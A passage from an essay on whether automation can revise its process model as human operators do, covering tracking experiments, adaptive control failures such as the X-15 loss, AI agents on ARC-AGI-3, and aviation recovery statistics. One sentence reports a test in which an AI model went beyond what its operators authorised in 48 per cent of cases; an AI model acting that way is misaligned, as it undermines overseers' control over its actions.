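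The students seem to have pressed the button when the error, or its rate of change, went well outside its usual range. Van Ham and colleagues found that the most unusual value shortly before each press was usually between two and six standard deviations from normal. They then tested a simple rule that signalled a change whenever either quantity passed a fixed limit. The best limit was 3.9 standard deviations, which gave a signal too early in about 9 per cent of runs and none at all in about 12 per cent. They chose and tested this limit on the same runs, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new people. Even so, the result supports the idea that people notice a change by comparing errors with what they have learned to expect, which they cannot do until they have learned how much error is normal for the process.

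Young's group had reported that people usually adapt fully within two to five seconds, depending on the change, which is sooner than most of the students pressed the button. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different changes and pressing a button takes perhaps half a second. But people may adapt before they notice a change. In the 1960s J. D. McDonnell noted cases in which operators adapted successfully to a changed process without reporting any change. The driver with the soft tyre might do the same if it lost air slowly enough, holding the wheel a little further to the right each minute without noticing.

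### Controlling compared with watching

In many automated systems, people monitor the machine instead of controlling it, so it matters whether they notice changes as readily as they would if they were in control. In 1969, Young found that people who watched a display while someone else did the tracking took two to five times as long to detect changes in the process as people who controlled it themselves. A. R. Ephrath found the opposite in 1975, when people in simulated landings missed fewer failures and noticed them sooner if an autopilot was handling the affected part of the task.

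Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, of failures in dynamic systems, set out to explain the disagreement. They recruited five young men from a basic flying course at the University of Illinois. In half the trials, each man used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target. In the other half, he watched an autopilot do it. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot's delay so that it tracked about as accurately as he did. The process was

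(1 − *a*)/*s* + *a*/*s*²

At *a* = 0.3, the stick mostly set the cursor's speed. Four or six times in each 150-second trial, *a* jumped to 0.9 and the stick mostly set the cursor's acceleration. The man then had six seconds to pull a trigger before the process went back to normal. After two days of practice, each man faced 30 such failures in each condition.

The men detected failures considerably faster when they were controlling than when they were watching, but they caught fewer of them. Averaging the five men's results gives a detection rate of about 48 per cent when controlling and 69 per cent when watching. They also gave slightly more false alarms when watching, pulling the trigger in about 14 per cent of the six-second intervals without a failure, against 12 per cent when controlling. After allowing for these false alarms, Wickens and Kessel describe control as much faster and only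 slightly less accurate. That fairly summarizes their combined measure, but an engineer who cares mainly about missed failures might prefer to have people watch.

Wickens and Kessel think the controllers were faster because they could feel themselves adapting. Within a second or two of a failure, the controllers were moving the stick faster to cope with the new process, which gave them a clue that the watchers lacked. But adapting also reduced the error on the screen. A controller who missed the early clue from his hands then had less error to see than a watcher, whose autopilot kept using the old rule and let the error grow. This would explain both the controllers' speed and their misses. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the timing of responses and correlations, and nobody ran a condition that removed the feel of the stick.

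Ephrath had attributed his result to workload, because controlling an aircraft takes more effort than watching one. To check this, Wickens and Kessel gave the men a second task, keeping an unstable cursor centred with the other hand. Detection got worse in both conditions, but the difference in detection speed between controlling and watching stayed about the same. They suggest instead that the type of failure matters. The failures in Ephrath's experiment pushed the aircraft gradually off its path without changing how it responded to the controls, so the pilot couldn't feel them through his hands. If that is right, controlling a process helps people notice when it responds differently, but not when it slowly drifts out of place. The explanation rests on comparing two small experiments that also differed in other ways.

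The five men had switched between controlling and watching throughout, so they knew from recent experience how the process felt even when they were watching. Wickens and Kessel expected watchers without that experience to do worse. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, later tested 18 people. This time, those in control detected changes both faster and more accurately than those watching. People who had practised controlling were also better at detecting changes when they moved to watching, but practice at watching did not help people who moved to controlling. A supervisor who used to do the job by hand may therefore notice things that a supervisor trained only to watch would miss, at least until the skill fades.

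### Choosing between models people already have

These experiments partly support Leveson's premise. People revise their control algorithms within seconds, and they can change the form of the algorithm as well as its gain. But the participants had already encountered both versions of the process. Van Ham and colleagues gave their students several practice runs with each version and several more in which the process switched between them. Wickens and Kessel let their men practise on the failed process, then showed them failures, each marked by a letter F on the screen.

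Someone trained in this way already has two process models and only needs to notice when to switch. Similarly, in Phatak's model of the adapting operator, a higher-level "supervisor" in the person's head compares the errors with a set of possible processes and picks the one that fits. Phatak called this a supervisory control algorithm, although it describes a person steering by hand rather than watching a computer. In the Illinois experiment, the change was a parameter revision in the strict sense, because *a* was already in the equation and only its value changed.

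Leveson's strongest cases require more than switching between known models. Nobody at Moerdijk had a second model to switch to, so people would have had to revise the structure of the one they had to catch the error. A test pilot who switches smoothly between two familiar sets of aircraft dynamics hasn't shown that she could make such a revision.

### Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault

Take an operator in charge of a storage tank with a floor area of 5 square metres. The flow meters show 400 litres a minute going in and 400 coming out, yet the level gauge is rising by 2 centimetres a minute, which would mean an extra 100 litres a minute. The operator's process model is a simple balance:

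floor area × rate of rise = inflow − outflow

She thinks of two explanations, a faulty flow meter and a drifting level gauge. To choose between them, she shuts the inlet and outlet valves for five minutes and watches both the gauge and a sight glass, a transparent tube on the side of the tank that shows the true level.

| Hypothesis | Change on the gauge | Change in the sight glass |
|---|---|---|
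| A flow meter is wrong | None | None |
| The level gauge is drifting | Up 10 cm | None |

This is a good test because the two hypotheses predict different results. But suppose the gauge and the sight glass both show a rise of 10 centimetres. With the valves shut, inflow and outflow should both be zero, and correcting a meter can't explain a real rise in level. Neither hypothesis accounts for the result, so she has to add something to the balance. Perhaps water is leaking into the tank from a cooling coil, or gas is forming in the liquid and making it swell. To find out what is missing, she needs knowledge from outside the equation, such as a drawing of the pipework or a memory of an earlier repair.

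Even an operator who weighs evidence carefully can miss this step. Suppose she starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely. The result is very improbable under both, say 1 per cent likely with a faulty meter (if a valve had also failed to close, for example) and 0.1 per cent with a drifting gauge. If she considers no other cause, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the faulty meter a probability of 91 per cent, but only because the drifting gauge fits the result even worse. Now suppose she had allowed a 10 per cent chance for "something I haven't thought of", and that such a cause would produce this result one time in five. The probability of an unknown cause is then 80 per cent. Real operators don't work out these figures, and the inputs are invented, but an operator who doesn't allow for an unlisted cause can become more and more sure of a wrong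 answer, which is one way to become fixated on it.

Slow processes are also harder to control. In tracking, people see the effect of an action within a fraction of a second, but in a large plant it may take minutes. If the crossover formula applied to a process with a five-minute delay, an operator who tried to correct more than about 31 per cent of the error per minute would set off a growing oscillation. She therefore has to act gently and wait, while other things change that could also explain what she sees. *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (Stringfellow, 2010) includes delayed feedback and a distant relationship between cause and effect among the human and organisational factors that contribute to accidents.

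The evidence on how well people diagnose unfamiliar faults is much weaker than the evidence on tracking, and nobody has an equation for it comparable to the crossover model. Ephrath used simulated landings, but he measured whether people noticed a failure, not whether they could explain it. Researchers have also put plant crews and pilots through faults in training simulators, which comes closer to what Leveson has in mind, but it is hard to collect enough attempts this way. Wickens and Kessel gave each man 30 failures in each condition, so they got 150 attempts per condition from only five people. A fault can be unfamiliar to a crew only once, so 150 first attempts at the same fault would require 150 crews, and qualified crews are scarce and expensive. If seven of ten crews diagnose a fault, the true success rate for such crews could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent.

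Success is also harder to define. In a tracking task, the computer records exactly when the process changed and how large the error was throughout. A plant crew may bring the plant to a safe state without ever identifying the fault, or identify it correctly and then choose the wrong response. Researchers have to infer what the crew believed at each moment from what its members say to each other, or ask them to think aloud, which may change how they think. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they are probably more suspicious of odd readings than they would be during an ordinary night shift.

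The researchers also choose the faults. Someone must already understand a fault to program it into the simulator, and a researcher who wants a usable result will tend to pick one that a crew could work out from the instruments. A simulator based on what people at Moerdijk believed before the explosion would have shown ethylbenzene warming the catalyst harmlessly, so even a crew that was very good at diagnosis could not have discovered the reaction in it.

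## Can automation revise its own process model?

Leveson's second premise is that an automated controller has a basically static control algorithm, which changes only when its designers update it. This describes a thermostat well, but engineers have been building controllers that change their own settings since the 1950s, and by September 2026 an AI system could work out the rules of games nobody had explained to it. How much these machines weaken the case for keeping people depends on what each kind can change and what happens when it makes the wrong change.

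### Looking up a setting

The simplest method is gain scheduling. The force of the air on an aircraft's elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, grows with the square of the airspeed, so at twice the speed the same movement has about four times the effect. An autopilot with a fixed gain would be sluggish at low speed or overcorrect at high speed. Designers work out gains for many combinations of speed and height and store them in a table. If 4 degrees of elevator corrects a certain error at 100 m/s, the table gives about 1 degree at 200 m/s.

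A pilot makes a similar adjustment by moving the stick less when the aircraft responds more strongly. But the pilot reacts to what the aircraft does, while the autopilot looks up a gain for the measured airspeed and never checks whether that gain works. If ice blocks the airspeed sensor, the autopilot uses the gain for the wrong speed. The designers made every revision in advance, and the software only chooses among them.

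### Learning a setting from the error

Model-reference adaptive control does respond to results. The designers describe how the process ought to respond in a small simulation, the reference model, which runs alongside the real process. The error, *e*, is the real output minus the reference model's output. An adjustment rule then changes some setting, θ, to shrink the error. The best-known rule came out of MIT in the late 1950s, and engineers still call it the MIT rule:

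dθ/dt = −γ · *e* · ∂*e*/∂θ

The last term is the sensitivity, which is how much the error changes for a small increase in θ, and γ sets how fast the rule adjusts θ. The rule is designed to reduce ½*e*². The slope of ½*e*² with respect to θ is *e* · ∂*e*/∂θ, so the rule moves θ in the direction that lowers ½*e*², at a rate proportional to the slope.

Take the cruise control with the trailer again, on a level road and without friction or drag. The engine supplies θ newtons for every metre per second by which the speed, *v*, falls short of the set speed, *r*. Dividing force by mass gives the acceleration:

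d*v*/d*t* = (θ/*m*)(*r* − *v*)

The designers chose θ = 400 for a car of 1,600 kg, so their reference model is

d*v*ₘ/d*t* = 0.25 (*r* − *v*ₘ)

With the trailer, θ/*m* is only 0.125 and the car closes the gap half as fast. Suppose the driver raises the set speed from 20 to 25 m/s. Four seconds later the reference model has reached 23.2 m/s and the car only 22.0, so *e* is about −1.2. A higher multiplier would have made the car faster, so the sensitivity is positive, at about 0.0038. If engineers switched the rule on at that moment with γ at 10,000, θ would start climbing by about 45 a second. Given enough changes of speed it should settle at 800, because 800/3,200 is again 0.25. (The exact sensitivity depends on the unknown mass, so in practice engineers use an approximation based on the reference model. If they set γ too high, the adjustment can itself become unstable.)

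This is a valid objection to the word "static", because the controller compensates for the trailer without an update, even though its designers never considered one. However, the controller revises only a parameter, one number in the control algorithm.

The rule also needs a difference between the car's behaviour and the reference model's before it can adjust θ. At a steady 25 m/s on a level road, the two match whatever the trailer weighs, so θ doesn't change until the car reaches the hill. An adaptive controller therefore needs what engineers call *persistent excitation*, meaning movement varied enough to reveal the right setting. Drivers deliberately create this variation when they test a rental car's brakes before joining the motorway.

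### Choosing from a list of faults

Some failures change a process too much or too suddenly for gradual adjustment. Engineers can prepare for these by building several models in advance, one for the healthy aircraft and one for each fault they expect, with a controller for each. A program compares every model's predictions with the sensor readings and switches to the controller whose model fits best.

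Suppose the list has two models, one of a healthy aircraft and one of an aircraft that has lost half its elevator. For a certain command, the first model predicts that the nose will rise at 4 degrees per second, and the second predicts 2. Readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the program initially assigns the damage a probability of 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, a reading of 2.3 raises that probability to 21 per cent, and a second, independent reading of 2.3 raises it to about 99 per cent. The program could select the right controller in well under a second, sooner than any pilot.

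Now suppose the elevator is intact but a mechanic has connected it backwards, so the nose falls at 4 degrees per second. That is 16 standard deviations from the healthy model's prediction and 12 from the damaged model's. The observation is extremely unlikely under both models, but less so under the damaged one, so the program assigns that model a probability close to 1. It then doubles its elevator movements to make up for the supposedly missing half, which drives the nose down faster.

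The storage-tank operator in the previous section made the same mistake when she considered only two causes. A designer can guard against it by having the program also check how badly the best model fits. A misfit of twelve standard deviations is far outside any reasonable limit, so the program could raise an alarm or fall back on a cautious default. The program can therefore detect that its list of models is incomplete, but switching between the models on the list can't produce the missing model of a reversed elevator.

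Controllers trained by machine learning often have similar limits. Engineers might train one on thousands of simulated cars weighing between 1,200 and 4,000 kg, until it can judge the weight from the car's last few responses and drive accordingly. They usually freeze the program after training. The controller still adapts well to any weight in that range, and perhaps somewhat beyond, but it has had no practice with ice if the simulator had none.

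### When adapting makes things worse

Suppose the car on the icy road uses the MIT rule and has a sensor that reads true road speed. When the driver presses "resume" at 72 km/h, the reference model accelerates at 1.25 m/s². The tyres can transmit only about 900 newtons, so the 1,600 kg car accelerates at less than half that rate and falls behind the model. The rule is built on the assumption that more force means more speed, so it raises the multiplier and the wheels spin faster. When the car reaches dry tarmac, the multiplier is still too high and the car surges forward. A fixed cruise control would also have spun the wheels, but it wouldn't have changed its settings in response.

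Adaptation can go wrong even when nothing much has happened. By about 1980, control theorists had proved that certain adaptive rules would keep a process stable, provided that its equations had the form the designers assumed. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT then tested such rules in simulation on a process that broke the assumption slightly. The designers' model was a simple lag, 2/(*s* + 1). The true process had an extra, much faster lag:

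2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229)

The extra term has little visible effect in ordinary use. The controller's output was *k*ᵣ times the command minus *k*ᵧ times the measured output, *y*. In the designers' model, the system is stable for any positive *k*ᵧ, but in the true process the late response causes a growing oscillation once *k*ᵧ exceeds 17, at a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles a second.

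The adaptive rule for the feedback gain was of the form

d*k*ᵧ/d*t* = γ · *e* · *y*

Even when the command is constant and everything is well adjusted, a small ripple disturbing the output makes the gain creep upwards for as long as the ripple lasts. The ripple appears in both *y* and *e*, so their product contains the ripple squared, which is never negative. With a command of 2, a ripple of 0.5 at the critical frequency and γ = 1, *k*ᵧ would rise from its correct value of 1 to the limit of 17 in about 75 seconds by a rough calculation, and the controller would appear to be working for most of that time.

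Rohrs's group found that a persistent disturbance at any frequency, or a command that oscillated at certain frequencies, could cause this drift. Critics objected that the examples were contrived, and theorists soon found remedies. One stops the adaptation while the error is small, another keeps pulling the gain back towards a default value, and a third keeps the gain within set bounds. An upper limit of 10 on *k*ᵧ would have kept Rohrs's process stable. But somebody has to choose the limit, which requires estimating how wrong the model might be. The remedies make adaptive control usable by adding new design assumptions.

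### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space and back. Its tail surfaces were powerful at low altitude but almost useless at the top of its flight, where the pilot relied on small thrusters. The third X-15 had an adaptive control system, the Honeywell MH-96, designed to make the aircraft respond the same way throughout the flight. It kept the gain as high as was safe. A control loop begins to oscillate slightly near its stability limit, so the MH-96 raised the gain until it detected a small oscillation and lowered it when the oscillation grew. This method needed no table of speeds and altitudes, and the aircraft had made 64 flights with it before 15 November 1967.

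That day an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment disrupted some of the controls as Michael Adams climbed towards 81 km. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams seems to have misread an instrument that could display either of two quantities, and he steered further off it. The X-15 went into a spin at about 70 km and five times the speed of sound.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 36 km, upside down and diving. Adams might still have recovered at that height, but the MH-96 had begun a large pitch oscillation that kept the system from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The control surfaces were apparently already moving as fast as their actuators could drive them, and the system's method for finding the right gain no longer worked under that condition. The oscillation grew until the aircraft broke up at around 19 km, killing Adams.

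The accident board traced the spin to the deviation in heading and Adams's response to it, not to the MH-96. It traced the destruction of the aircraft to the oscillation. Adams's false process model created the emergency, and the MH-96's false model of its own adaptation then removed the chance to escape. Its designers had counted on oscillation as a sign that the gain was too high. In the dive the oscillation appeared, but the correction failed.

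### Checking software that changes itself

Software engineers call programs like these self-adaptive systems. Most repeat four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four draw on a shared store of knowledge, which serves as a process model. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which changes how the managed part does it. In a self-driving car, the managed part might apply the brakes and the managing part might adjust them for the road surface.

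Diemert and Weber point out that earlier methods for analysing self-adaptive systems looked for hazards only in the managed part. A car with working brakes can still stop too late if the managing part, the software that adjusts the brakes, has set them for the wrong conditions. Diemert and Weber therefore apply STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to both parts. For the brakes, an analyst would ask what happens if the software fails to change the settings on ice, changes them when the road is dry, changes them too late or changes them back too soon.

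How much engineers can establish beforehand depends on what the software may change. Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types, illustrated here with a car and an autopilot.

| Type | What the software may change | When someone shows that it is safe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects safety | No need | Dimming the dashboard at night |
| I | It picks from a list in which every option is safe in all conditions | During design | Two brake settings, both adequate on any surface |
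| II | It picks from a list in which each option is safe only in certain conditions | During design, plus a check of the conditions in operation | A gain schedule based on airspeed |
| III | Options that nobody listed, or could show to be safe, during design | In operation | The MIT rule with no limits on θ |

Leveson's argument applies most strongly to Type III systems. With the first three types, the designers have considered every setting the software can reach. They may still be wrong about the conditions, and then the software has no other settings to use. A Type III system can try something its designers never considered, but it must also check whether the new option is safe, and that check relies on its own process model. On the icy road, a check based on an equation that left out grip would have approved the higher multiplier. Runtime checks can still be useful. A separate monitor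 that compared wheel speed with road speed would catch the error, if somebody had thought to build one.

People can join the loop at any step. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) design this for drones that search for people in emergencies. Each drone plans for itself, but a person can change the mission, take over a task by hand or be asked for help when the software's confidence is low. They warn that the person and the machine can form competing plans and work against each other. They give the example of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that were lost after flight software named MCAS pushed the nose down because of false angle readings. The pilots struggled to raise it, but MCAS had no means of detecting the conflict.

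Self-adaptation makes the supervisor's job harder in another way. If a cruise control changes its own multiplier, the driver's model of it becomes outdated without warning, and what she learned last week about pressing "resume" may no longer hold. Cleland-Huang and colleagues want continually updated displays that show what the machine has done and plans to do, because a snapshot of its state is out of date within seconds. A good adaptive controller also masks a fault while compensating for it, which makes the change harder for drivers and pilots to feel.

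### Working out rules that nobody supplied

None of the methods so far adds a cause that its designers left out. In *Appropriate automation* (Control Engineering, 2014), the human-factors specialists Steven Harris and Jennifer McGovern Narkevicius argued that people should take this step. They built on the psychologist Paul Fitts, who argued in the early 1950s that machines are better at deduction and people at induction. By induction they mean producing a possible answer, often by guessing, and testing it against the world. All diagnosis works this way. Their rule of thumb was to give induction to people and have machines support them with deduction.

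Harris and Narkevicius based their view partly on the fact that an induction problem has no single correct answer that every observer would compute from the same evidence. This doesn't show that machines can't do induction, because a program can guess and check, as a mechanic does, without needing a provably correct answer. They qualified their claim with "not yet", and thought that IBM's question-answering system Watson might soon make it necessary to reconsider.

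ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something close to what they had in mind. A player gets a grid of coloured shapes and a few controls, with no instructions. The player must act and watch what happens to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the set in March 2026, the best AI score was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50 per cent (as rescored in April). Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent by 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

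Part of the early weakness was memory. Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness dropped the reasoning of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol between moves. The harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it retains from one move to the next. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long histories, the same model tripled its score. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

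ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September results for both arrangements. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and preserves only the notes a model chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning. The Standard score is the one to compare with other models, while the Provider Adapter score is a better measure of what Astra can do when it keeps its reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, against 35.2 per cent on the Standard one.

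The score depends on both finishing and using few actions. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games.

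Astra's notes and programs show how it did this. In one maze game it had a sandbox where it could write and run code, which the human players did not have. It first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added rules for combat with guards, and then a model of moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the screen. Adding combat and patrols to a model of corridors is structural revision, and the driver with the soft tyre went through much the same steps.

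As far as anyone has described, Astra's program stays the same throughout a game. Astra does revise the model of the game that it builds in its notes and code. A static program can therefore revise a process model, including its form, so the second premise of Leveson's argument is false if it covers every machine available in late 2026. The premise is still true of most of the controllers she had in mind, such as autopilots and plant protection systems, whose behaviour designers fix so that they can test it.

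### What the games leave out

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says that real tasks make the same demands on agents. This is true, but real tasks also make other demands. ARC Prize's later account of Astra notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

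The games are turn-based, so nothing changes while the player thinks. Adams had no such pause in the X-15, and neither does a pilot whose process has just changed from *K*/*s* to *K*/*s*². Players also see the result of each move at once, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect, whereas operators of a chemical plant can't count on either.

A game also gives the player everything needed to solve it. The control room at Moerdijk did not, since no display showed that the catalyst had changed. An agent as capable as Astra might have suspected a reaction from the way the temperature rose, but only if a sensor reading showed the rise. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure whether a player would think to seek information from outside the game, as someone would by asking the catalyst's maker a question.

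The largest difference between the games and a plant is the harm a wrong guess can do. Players of ARC-AGI-3 learn by trying things, and a bad move wastes an action or loses a level that they can start again. In a plant, an experiment can cause an accident. Suppose each exploratory action carries a 1 per cent chance of serious and irreversible harm. Someone who needs 20 actions to understand the process has an 18 per cent chance of causing such harm, compared with just under 10 per cent for someone who needs ten. Astra's ability to learn from few actions is therefore valuable outside the games. But an operator usually wants an action that is both informative and harmless, such as shutting two valves on a tank for five minutes, and the games do not reward choosing it over a dangerous action that reveals just as much.

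### AI agents as operators

Few trials have come closer to real operations, and most of those measure whether a machine can do a job under expected conditions. In early 2022 the Japanese firms Yokogawa and JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It coped with changes in the weather, among other things, but engineers had every reason to expect those changes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96 per cent. At that rate, a line that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would have 40 failures, though somebody could fix these by picking up the misplaced part or stopping the line. The success rate also doesn't show what the robot would do if the parts, the lighting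 and the conveyor all changed in a way nobody had planned for.

Tests with simulated robots give a better hint of flexibility. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 per cent for the previous Fable. Fable 5.2 improved even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Astra had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 two months earlier but did poorly on this test, which involved moving objects, so skill at finding the rules of a game doesn't automatically carry over to physical control.

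Cloud computing suits AI operators better, since the process is software and engineers can often reverse a bad change. IBM's ITBench, published in early 2025, tested agents on diagnosing and repairing faults in simulated computer services. The best agents of the time resolved fewer than one in seven of the reliability faults. Several generations of models have appeared since, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to nearly perfect in six months, so the ITBench figure is a baseline and weak evidence of what agents can do now.

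An agent that is free to find new ways to reach its goal can also go beyond what its operators authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a company test in which GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

Researchers could in one respect test an AI operator on unfamiliar faults far better than they can test people, because engineers can restore the AI to its original state after each attempt and give it the same surprise again. If it brought a simulated plant to a safe state in all 150 attempts, its true failure rate on that fault would probably be below about 2 per cent. But choosing the faults would be as hard as it is with human crews, and no number of attempts would reveal a reaction that the simulator left out.

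## How often do operators prevent harm by adapting?

Laboratory tasks show what people can do when a process changes, but not how often that ability prevents accidents in service. Measuring that requires observing ordinary work and recording both the problems and their outcomes. Airlines come closest to doing this with the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and note what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it.

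### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

The best-known figures come from a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry. PARC/CAST (2013) obtained LOSA data from 9,155 flights around the world. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of the flights and bad weather as a threat on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally planned it and entered it in the flight computer.

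A threat in LOSA is something outside the crew's control that they have to manage to keep the flight safe. Threats include both an engine failure and a minor fault that takes the crew a minute to handle with a checklist.

The group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, which were serious enough to be formally investigated but didn't meet the definition of an accident. Malfunctions were a factor in 15 per cent of the accidents (about four) and in more than half of the incidents. PARC/CAST describes these incidents as cases where pilots successfully dealt with the risk. However, an event often counts as an incident because it ended well, so good recoveries are to be expected among them. The group also picked events that involved flight-path automation, and it warns that its percentages don't show rates across all accidents and incidents.

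### A ratio of 157,000 to one

People more often quote the statistic that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. In 2016 Uber cited pilot error when it argued that the safest course for air taxis was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. In a set of NASA slides, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) answered this kind of reasoning with what he called a thought experiment.

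Holbrook used data on worldwide jet traffic from 2007 to 2016, which included 244 million departures and 388 accidents. He attributed 80 per cent of the accidents to human error, then applied the 20 per cent malfunction figure to all the flights without an accident.

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 310 | 48,799,922 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 78 | 195,199,690 |
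| Total | 388 | 243,999,612 |

Pilots managed a malfunction on about 157,000 flights for every accident involving human error (48,799,922 divided by 310). Holbrook argued that anyone who studies only accidents ignores nearly everything pilots do, and the table supports that. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) repeats the comparison with the same data.

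It would be a mistake to read the ratio as accidents prevented against accidents caused. For that, we would need to know what fraction of the malfunctions, *q*, would have ended in an accident if no pilot had been there:

accidents prevented = 48.8 million × *q*

If *q* is one in 10,000, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents, roughly 16 times as many as they contributed to. If it is one in a million, they prevented about 49, roughly a sixth as many as they contributed to. The famous ratio is the break-even point, since pilots prevented as many accidents as they contributed to if *q* is one in 157,000. The true value seems quite likely to be higher than that, because malfunctions include engine failures, but nobody has measured it.

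The inputs are also rougher than the eight-digit totals suggest. LOSA observers recorded that a malfunction was a threat, which does not show that a pilot's action made a difference. The 80 per cent is the top of a range drawn from civil and military flying combined, though using 70 per cent would only raise the ratio to about 180,000. Sampling error hardly matters, because the 20 per cent would be accurate to within about one percentage point if the 9,155 flights were a random sample.

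A larger problem is that the table counts human errors only when they end in an accident. Pilots also make mistakes on flights that land safely, and some of the problems they fix are ones they caused. Removing pilots would eliminate those errors along with the fixes.

### Why recoveries are hard to count

Accidents are investigated, but when operators prevent one, there is often no record of it. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a problem from the Second World War. Engineers wanted to armour bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that they should armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite sample to Wald's, since they examine the aircraft that had accidents and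 know little about the others.

Aviation databases have detailed codes for errors but mostly record good recoveries only in free-text narratives. Pilots and controllers also told Holbrook and colleagues that they saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, so they had little reason to report it. PARC/CAST read 734 incident reports from pilots and controllers, but cautioned that how often people report an event doesn't show how often it happens. Nuclear power has a similar gap. American plants must report events such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and safety system failures, but a crew that notices an odd reading and prevents a shutdown usually has nothing to report.

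The NASA team tried several ways of finding the missing recoveries. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe an unplanned event from routine flying. The pilots talked about expecting a procedure not to work, buying time, and waiting until they knew more. The interviews give a good picture of how pilots adapt, but the interviewers didn't ask how often they do. In a survey of control tower staff, 92 per cent said they showed resilience at least once a day, and 75 per cent said they made a traffic decision that the written procedures did not specify at least once a week. The staff were estimating their own behaviour, and most such decisions presumably keep traffic moving rather than prevent a collision.

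Flight recorders offer a more objective count. The team took 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down, and trained a program to find the patterns that came before the excess speed. They then looked for flights with the same warning pattern that never exceeded the limit. On one, the crew had reset the target speed in time, and on another they had slowed the descent. Applied to millions of flights, this method could give an actual rate of recovery, at least for speed. But the recorder doesn't show what the pilots were thinking, and flying too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than an accident.

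Even a very large sample may not show whether anyone adapted. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published path and altitudes of their arrival route. Some of the other flights were avoiding storms and some crews may have been careless, but the flight tracks could look the same in both cases.

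Unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not settled for landing, are just as ambiguous. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon them and go around. In the LOSA data, crews did so in only 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Another 87 per cent ended in a landing with everything within limits, and 10 per cent ended safely with some limit exceeded. We can't tell from the outcomes which of these 97 per cent were skilful recoveries and which were rule violations that happened to end well. Going around was also hazardous, since 98 per cent of the go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

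Hospitals have a better denominator, because they record complications whether or not the patient survives. In 2009 Amir Ghaferi and colleagues published a study of 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in American hospitals. Major complications were about equally common in the hospitals with the highest and the lowest death rates (18 and 16 per cent). But 21 per cent of patients with a major complication died in the high-mortality hospitals, compared with 12.5 per cent in the low-mortality ones. The low-mortality hospitals were apparently better at rescuing these patients. The study still doesn't show how often staff adapted, because a rescue may consist of noticing an infection early and giving the standard drug.

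The hardest thing to establish is what automation would have done alone. On many flights with a malfunction, a backup system has probably taken over before the crew open the checklist. On others the crew do something essential, but only because the designers left it to them. PARC/CAST found that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots in this way. For example, some holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and pilots are supposed to catch the errors. Regulators may also accept less precise or less reliable equipment because they assume a pilot will make up for its limits. Removing pilots from today's aircraft would therefore be dangerous, but engineers designing a pilotless aircraft would have to check the stored patterns some other way.

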